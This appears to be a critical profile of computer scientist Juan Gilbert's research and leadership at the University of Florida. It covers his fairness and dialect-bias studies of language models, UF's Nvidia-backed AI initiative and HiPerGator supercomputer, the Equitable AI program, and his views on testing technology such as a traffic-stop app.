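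Richardson and colleagues chart the loss of accuracy rather than give a single number. Accuracy fell slowly as they removed the first examples, then quickly as the data ran out, so a practitioner has to find a good stopping point. AIhub's *A principled approach for data bias mitigation* (2026) describes a newer method that calculates exactly how many data points to add or remove. The method also lets an expert set a target other than zero, which would suit the lender whose groups really differ in repayment.

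The paper's results were least useful to independent auditors, because estimating influence from a model's outputs alone, without its training data or inner workings, didn't reliably reduce the gap. All the main tests also used logistic regression, a simple model for which the Hessian is easy to calculate exactly, but it has to be approximated for a large neural network.

Relabeling is hard to defend outside a benchmark. In the census data, it can mean recording that someone who earned less than $50,000 earned more. The resulting model may be fairer, but a practitioner would have to explain the false record to the same managers who found the older methods too obscure.

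No practitioners tried the method, which is also odd for a paper Gilbert co-wrote, given that blind voters in Alabama tried Prime III. The method was tested on three datasets, and the four situations in the table come from earlier research on what practitioners say they need. The experiments show that the method can narrow a gap, but not that the people it was designed for would find it easier to use or explain.

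### Questions in African American and West African English

These methods need data on which group each person belongs to. A chatbot usually has no such data, but it does have a sample of how each person writes. Coggins, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *That Ain’t Right*, tested whether language models answer the same question equally well when it is asked in different kinds of English. All seven authors, including Gilbert, were at UF.

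The team took factual questions from SQuAD, a widely used test set, and translated them into African American Vernacular English, which about 30 million Americans speak, and West African Pidgin English, which has an estimated 140 million speakers. They used an online tool for the first dialect and a trained translation model for the second, and a speaker of the dialects reviewed the results. They translated 1,000 questions but scored the answers to only 100, because three people had to judge the answers by hand. Three models answered three versions of each question, for a total of 900 answers. The judges agreed closely on the answers they had in common.

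These are the numbers of wrong answers out of 100:

| Model | Standard American | African American | West African Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45 | 48 | 53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54 | 57 | 64 |
| Grok 2 | 56 | 55 | 69 |

African American English made almost no difference, but Pidgin added 8 to 13 errors per model. Coggins and colleagues found the increase statistically significant for GPT-4o mini (p = 0.032) and Grok (p = 0.007), but not for Gemini (p = 0.075).

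Those p-values are somewhat too low. The test treats each model's score in standard English as exact, although that score also comes from only 100 questions. Allowing for chance in both scores, as if they came from separate sets of questions, gives about 0.07 for GPT-4o mini and 0.03 for Grok. Since all the versions used the same questions, a question-by-question comparison would be better and might give a stronger result. All three models did worse in Pidgin, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

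The models rarely indicated that they didn't understand. One misread the West African interjection "Chai" in a question about NASA as a scientist's name. A user who gets a confident answer to a question they didn't ask may not realize that dialect contributed to the error.

The models got about half the questions wrong even in standard English, partly because the researchers left out the passages that come with SQuAD's questions and contain the answers. Some of the official answers were also out of date. Many of the errors therefore have nothing to do with dialect, and they make its effect harder to see.

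The translations are a bigger worry. According to the paper, Pidgin usually drops "the" and "a", yet its sample question keeps both, in "di amazon rainforest towards a tippin' point". The models may have struggled partly because the Pidgin was machine-made and few people would write it. Researchers can avoid this by starting from real usage, as Dunlap and McCoy (2026) did in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*. They used interviews and tweets to establish how native speakers use the dialect, then compared three models' writing with it.

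Other studies have found larger problems with African American English than the UF team did. *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025) reports gaps in models' accuracy on reasoning tasks and in how sophisticated and readable their explanations were. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, rewrote multiple-choice questions in several nonstandard varieties of English and found that accuracy fell by up to 20%. Some grammatical rules lowered accuracy much more than others, which gives developers specific rules to work on.

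The UF result doesn't contradict these findings. A drop of several points could easily go unnoticed with 100 questions, and a model may recall a fact from a few key words, whereas a reasoning problem requires it to follow the whole sentence. Newer models have since replaced all three that the team tested, so the scores are dated. The computing needed to repeat the experiment is cheap, since all the model queries together cost less than $15.

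## Chairing computer science during UF's AI initiative, 2015 to 2026

Gilbert came to UF from Clemson in 2014 as one of the first professors UF hired under a program to raise its national standing. Less than a year later, he became chair of the Department of Computer and Information Science and Engineering. Diverse, a magazine about higher education, reported that four of the six Black computer science faculty members at Clemson's School of Computing moved to UF with him.

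UF's AI initiative began five years into Gilbert's term as chair, and other people designed most of it. His only named role in the plan was to lead the Equitable AI program.

### The 2020 agreement

In July 2020 UF and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a $70 million partnership. Chris Malachowsky, a UF graduate who co-founded Nvidia, gave $25 million. Nvidia gave another $25 million in hardware, software, training and services, and UF put in $20 million. UF also pledged to hire 100 more faculty members focused on AI, according to the University of Florida's *UF announces $70 million artificial intelligence partnership with NVIDIA*.

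Nvidia's contribution is hard to value because Nvidia sets the prices of its own products. Giving away hardware can also lead to later sales. When UF replaced the machine in 2025, it spent $24 million on new Nvidia equipment.

NVIDIA reports that the state of Florida also provided $100 million for a new data center and $15 million a year to hire the 100 faculty members, or $150,000 a year for each. Together, these would come to $175 million over five years, two and a half times the amount in the headline.

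Gilbert ran one department in one of UF's 16 colleges, while others led university-wide AI efforts. *The making of an AI powerhouse* (2025), an Inside Higher Ed article that UF paid for, credits Joseph Glover with designing AI Across the Curriculum, the plan to teach AI in every subject, while he was UF's provost. Since 2022 UF has coordinated its AI teaching through the AI² Center, which Hans van Oostrom directs, and the university's research computing staff run the supercomputer.

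### HiPerGator

The AI hardware in HiPerGator, UF's supercomputer, is mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. Training a neural network mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, and GPUs can share that work.

When GPUs train a model together, each one often holds a copy of the model and processes different examples. Each GPU calculates how its copy should change, then the GPUs average their changes over a network and update every copy the same way. With a billion parameters and 16 bits per change, each GPU has to send 16 gigabits, which takes at least 0.08 seconds at 200 gigabits per second and 0.04 seconds at 400. Training repeats this exchange many thousands of times, so a slow network leaves expensive GPUs idle.

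UF has installed two generations of this hardware since the agreement:

| | Announced in 2020 | Completed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia systems | 140 DGX A100 | 63 DGX B200 |
| GPUs | 1,120 | 504 |
| Network speed | 200 gigabits per second | 400 gigabits per second |

The number of GPUs fell by more than half, but each new one is much faster. UF expected the 2020 machine to reach 700 petaflops, or 700 million billion calculations per second, in the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can work with. Many scientific simulations need higher precision and run more slowly.

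UF calls HiPerGator the fastest AI supercomputer that an American university owns and operates. This ranking leaves out national laboratories and AI companies, whose largest machines are far bigger.

The University of Florida's *AI year in review* (2026) reports that the supercomputer's active users include more than 1,500 students and 3,700 faculty and staff. Faculty at Florida's other public universities and at universities in the Southeastern Conference, UF's athletic league, can also use it. Campus Technology's *University of Florida Invests in Supercomputer Upgrade for AI, Research* describes projects such as a flood simulation to help Jacksonville plan evacuations and a virtual copy of UF's cancer center for training medical staff.

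UF says HiPerGator supported $566 million of its outside research awards in the 2025–26 academic year. It also says that its AI research awards since 2017 total $511 million. By UF's count, therefore, most of the research that relies on the machine is probably not AI research.

Most of Gilbert's fairness research didn't need a machine like this. The simple models in the 2023 bias paper can run on a laptop, and the chatbots in the dialect test ran on their makers' computers.

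### The department under Gilbert

Gilbert says he led more than 55 faculty members and over 4,000 students, with an annual budget of more than $10 million. The University of Florida's *Professor and Chair, Computer & Information Science & Engineering* (2025), an advertisement for a permanent successor, lists 55 faculty members but only about 3,200 students (nearly 2,600 undergraduates, more than 450 master's students and 165 doctoral students). The advertisement may leave out some online students, or enrollment may have fallen from a peak. The ratio of students to faculty is high by either count, at about 58 to 1 using UF's numbers and 73 to 1 using Gilbert's.

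During Gilbert's term, the department created an online degree and a doctoral program in human-centered computing, like the one he had created at Clemson. He kept supervising research, and 23 of the 40 doctoral graduates he lists finished between 2015 and 2025.

Patrick Traynor, Gilbert's associate chair, became interim chair in July 2025. In the University of Florida's *Familiar faces selected to lead UF Engineering departments* (2025), he credits Gilbert with more than doubling the department's research spending. Prices in the United States rose by roughly a third over the same decade, so if Traynor didn't adjust for inflation, the real increase may be closer to 50%. Kevin Butler, a security researcher, became permanent chair in 2026.

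It is unclear how much of the department's growth came from the AI initiative. In its advertisement, UF credits its investment in AI with expanding the department's infrastructure, and the department also has new headquarters. But demand for computer science was rising long before 2020. When Gilbert became chair in 2015, Glover described "unprecedented growth" in the subject in the University of Florida's *Announcing New CISE Chair Juan Gilbert, Ph.D*.

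The advertisement lists 41 tenured and tenure-track professors, of whom only six were assistant professors, the usual starting rank. New professors generally spend five or six years at that rank, so most who started their careers at UF after the 2020 announcement would still have held it in December 2025. The department therefore probably gained few junior professors from the initiative, unless they left or won early promotion. It may have hired at more senior ranks.

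This fits van Oostrom's account in the University of Florida's *From education to innovation*. He says UF spread more than 100 new AI faculty members across its colleges instead of concentrating them in science and engineering. An even split would have given the engineering college about six for its 11 departments.

Sonja Schmer-Galunder, an anthropologist who has studied algorithmic bias and hate speech, holds a professorship in AI and ethics in the department and leads an engineering program on the subject. It's hard to tell how the initiative changed the department's teaching, because UF's published course figures cover the whole university.

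### The Equitable AI program

UF announced the Equitable AI program as part of its agreement with Nvidia. Gilbert would lead faculty from across the university in creating standards and certifications for AI tools that were "cognizant of bias, unethical practice and legal and moral issues." UF said Nvidia would contribute expertise to the program, among other initiatives. Campus Technology's *U Florida Announces Plans for Fastest AI Supercomputer in Academia* (2020) listed the program among UF's commitments.

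The announcement didn't name any other members or give a budget or deadline. Gilbert lists himself as chair of UF's Equitable AI Working Group for 2020 and 2021 only. In January 2021 he gave a talk on equitable AI and bias in computing systems, and that April he gave a keynote called "Equitable AI: Using AI to Achieve Diversity in Admissions," a subject he had worked on long before the program existed.

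There is no public sign that the program ever produced a standard or certification. In 2026 a page on UF's website, *A Transformational Partnership*, still described the program in the present tense but didn't name a standard, a certified product or a member. The working group seems to have stopped in 2021, and the page is weak evidence that anything has continued since.

Why it stopped isn't clear, but the job was difficult. A certificate needs a measure of fairness, a passing score and someone to check the product. The error-free lender in the previous section would pass a standard based on errors but fail one based on equal approval rates. Gilbert and Richardson published their fairness review in 2021, while the working group was active, but getting a university to choose a definition is much harder than reviewing the competing ones.

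Even if the standard had been finished, companies would have had little reason to pay for a voluntary certificate they might fail, unless their buyers or a regulator asked for it. Nvidia's involvement could also have raised doubts about UF's independence if UF had certified products that ran on Nvidia's chips.

UF has made other commitments on AI ethics. In 2022 it endorsed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that began at the Vatican (University of Florida, 2022). It also joined a National Humanities Center program on teaching responsible AI. According to the university's *Fully Engaged with AI*, all UF majors and certificates in AI and data science now require a course called Ethics, Data, and Technology. The course is a concrete result, but it teaches students and doesn't certify tools.

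UF also has a Working Group in AI Ethics and Policy, which brings together computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and social scientists. UF's *Changing Technologies, Enduring Questions* describes the group's purpose as giving guidance and promoting research, and doesn't mention certification. Gilbert's website says he serves on the group, but he isn't among the nine members UF profiles.

### Current posts and course counts

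After stepping down as chair, Gilbert advised the engineering dean on national engagement, and in 2026 he became a Provost Fellow. According to the University of Florida's *Juan E. Gilbert, Ph.D*, he will work with the AI² Center on its annual conference and on AI Scholars, a program in which faculty mentor students on AI research. His website also lists him as program chair of the Artificial Intelligence University Summit and faculty lead for UF's first group of undergraduate AI fellows. These posts involve him more directly in university-wide AI education than his work as chair did.

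Nearly 480 people from 129 institutions attended the 2026 AI² Summit in Orlando, according to the University of Florida's *AI² Summit highlights urgency, opportunity of AI in higher education* (2026). The summit appears to be the center's annual conference under a new name.

President Biden appointed Gilbert in 2024 to the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation, but the role probably ended sooner than Gilbert expected. On April 24, 2026, the White House reportedly emailed all 22 members to dismiss them and gave no reason, according to *National Science Board Dismissed* (2026), a notice from FABBS, a federation of scientific societies. Gilbert gives his term as 2024 to 2026, so he was presumably one of the 22.

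As of 2026, UF has more than 200 AI courses and 300 faculty members who focus on AI. Each year, 14,000 students, about a quarter of the student body, enroll in AI courses, and 71% of spring 2026 graduates had taken at least one. UF hired about 100 of the 300 faculty members for the initiative, and some of the others were already teaching there.

These counts measure how many students AI courses reach, but not what the students learn. UF's categories range from using AI to building it, so a student who trained a neural network and one who practiced writing prompts could each count once. To measure learning, UF could test students before and after a course and compare their gains with those of similar students who didn't take it. Gilbert's tutoring system Arthur checked learning more directly than these counts do, by quizzing students on every concept.

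### Testing before or after release

Gilbert said on ACM ByteCast in May 2024 that nobody can predict how AI will change society, because people find out whether a system works only when they deploy and evaluate it. His example was facial recognition. Police expected it to help them find criminals and didn't know beforehand that it misidentified people and was less accurate for some demographic groups than others.

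They could have known a lot of it. Anyone with labeled photographs of people from different groups can run the software and count the wrong matches before a police officer uses it. Suppose the software wrongly matches 1 in 1,000 pairs of photos of different people in one group and 1 in 100 in another. With 10,000 such pairs from each group, a test would produce about 10 false matches in the first group and 100 in the second.

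The same is true of two other cases that The Alligator describes. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, read too high for patients with darker skin, so clinicians sometimes missed life-threatening conditions. A manufacturer can check for this by comparing the readings with blood samples from volunteers with different skin tones. Amazon scrapped a recruiting tool in 2018 because it marked down women's résumés. A tester could find that problem by submitting each résumé twice, changing only the details that reveal the applicant's sex.

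Gilbert's argument is stronger on how people use a system. One detective may treat a facial recognition match as a lead to check, while another treats it as proof. Testing the system on a set of photographs can't predict how often a tired detective will skip the check, and a trial with volunteers may not either, because the volunteers know someone is watching.

Still, waiting for deployment means that mistakes harm the people the system judges. Gilbert says that when an AI project fails, its owners have to abandon it. A police department can do that, but abandoning the system doesn't undo the harm to someone who spent a night in jail because of a false match. Systems that could cause more serious and permanent harm need more testing before release.

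Gilbert has been more cautious in practice than his remark suggests. Blind people in Alabama tried Prime III years before a state used it in an election. He was answering a question about predicting AI's future, so he may not have meant to argue against early testing. In April 2026 he told The Alligator that bias is severe in some fields "because they have real world consequences", which is a good reason to look for it early.

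### Virtual Traffic Stop

Gilbert cites Virtual Traffic Stop, a phone app for drivers and police, as an example of a technology that people must try in real use. The idea came from his students. He found them in the lab one day, upset about people getting shot during routine traffic stops, and they decided to build something.

A driver installs the app and registers a car in advance. When an officer pulls the car over, the driver can start a video call before the officer walks up to the window. The officer explains the reason for the stop, and the driver can say who is in the car and whether there is a legal gun in it. A third person, such as a teenager's parent, can join. Drivers who are deaf or have trouble speaking can type instead. The app records the call and later gives both sides a copy.

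Gilbert argues that officers who react badly at traffic stops often say afterward that they didn't know something. Officers are supposed to learn it during the call, before anyone is close enough to panic. The call could also shorten the time they spend standing beside traffic, where passing cars can hit them.

In 2024 UF's campus police department was the only one with the app. Gilbert said it works and predicted that every car would eventually have it built in, but he gave no results on injuries or the use of force. The prediction is premature by his own rule about deployment and evaluation.

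Evaluating the app would be hard because injuries are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one stop in 1,000 injures someone and the app halves that risk. By the usual formula, a study would need about 47,000 stops each with and without the app to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A campus police force couldn't do that alone. It could more easily measure how long officers stand in the road, or whether drivers tell them about a gun before they see it.

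A trial would also have to look for new dangers. To start the call, the driver has to reach for a phone, and a nervous officer could mistake that for reaching for a weapon. Waiting for a weak connection could make both people more tense. Drivers who register may also be calmer or more careful than those who don't, so comparing the two groups could make the app look better than it is. A fairer trial would equip randomly chosen patrol shifts and compare all their stops with those on the other shifts, whether or not the driver had the app.

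### Jobs and catastrophic risk

On ByteCast, Gilbert called AI's effect on jobs "undecided." He was certain that AI would change society but said that people who claim to know how far it will go "really don't." He also said that designers should put people first where technology could take away someone's job.

Malachowsky was much more confident at the 2026 summit. "Anything that's a task is going to get automated," he told the audience, and he urged universities to teach judgment and the management of AI tools. The two views are partly compatible, because an employer that automates a task could either cut the job or give the worker something else to do. But Malachowsky's company sells the hardware for the automation, and Gilbert's uncertainty is easier to defend than a prediction about every task.

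Gilbert doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI could kill huge numbers of people or permanently escape human control. The titles of his talks from 2014 to 2026 cover subjects such as voting, admissions, bias, mentoring and teaching, and the risk didn't come up in the ByteCast interview. He may think it is small, or serious but outside his field, or nobody may have asked him. Juan Claudio Nino, a materials scientist in UF's ethics working group, asks whether powerful technology should have a "kill switch" and who should have access to it. Gilbert belongs to the same group, but his membership doesn't show how he would answer.
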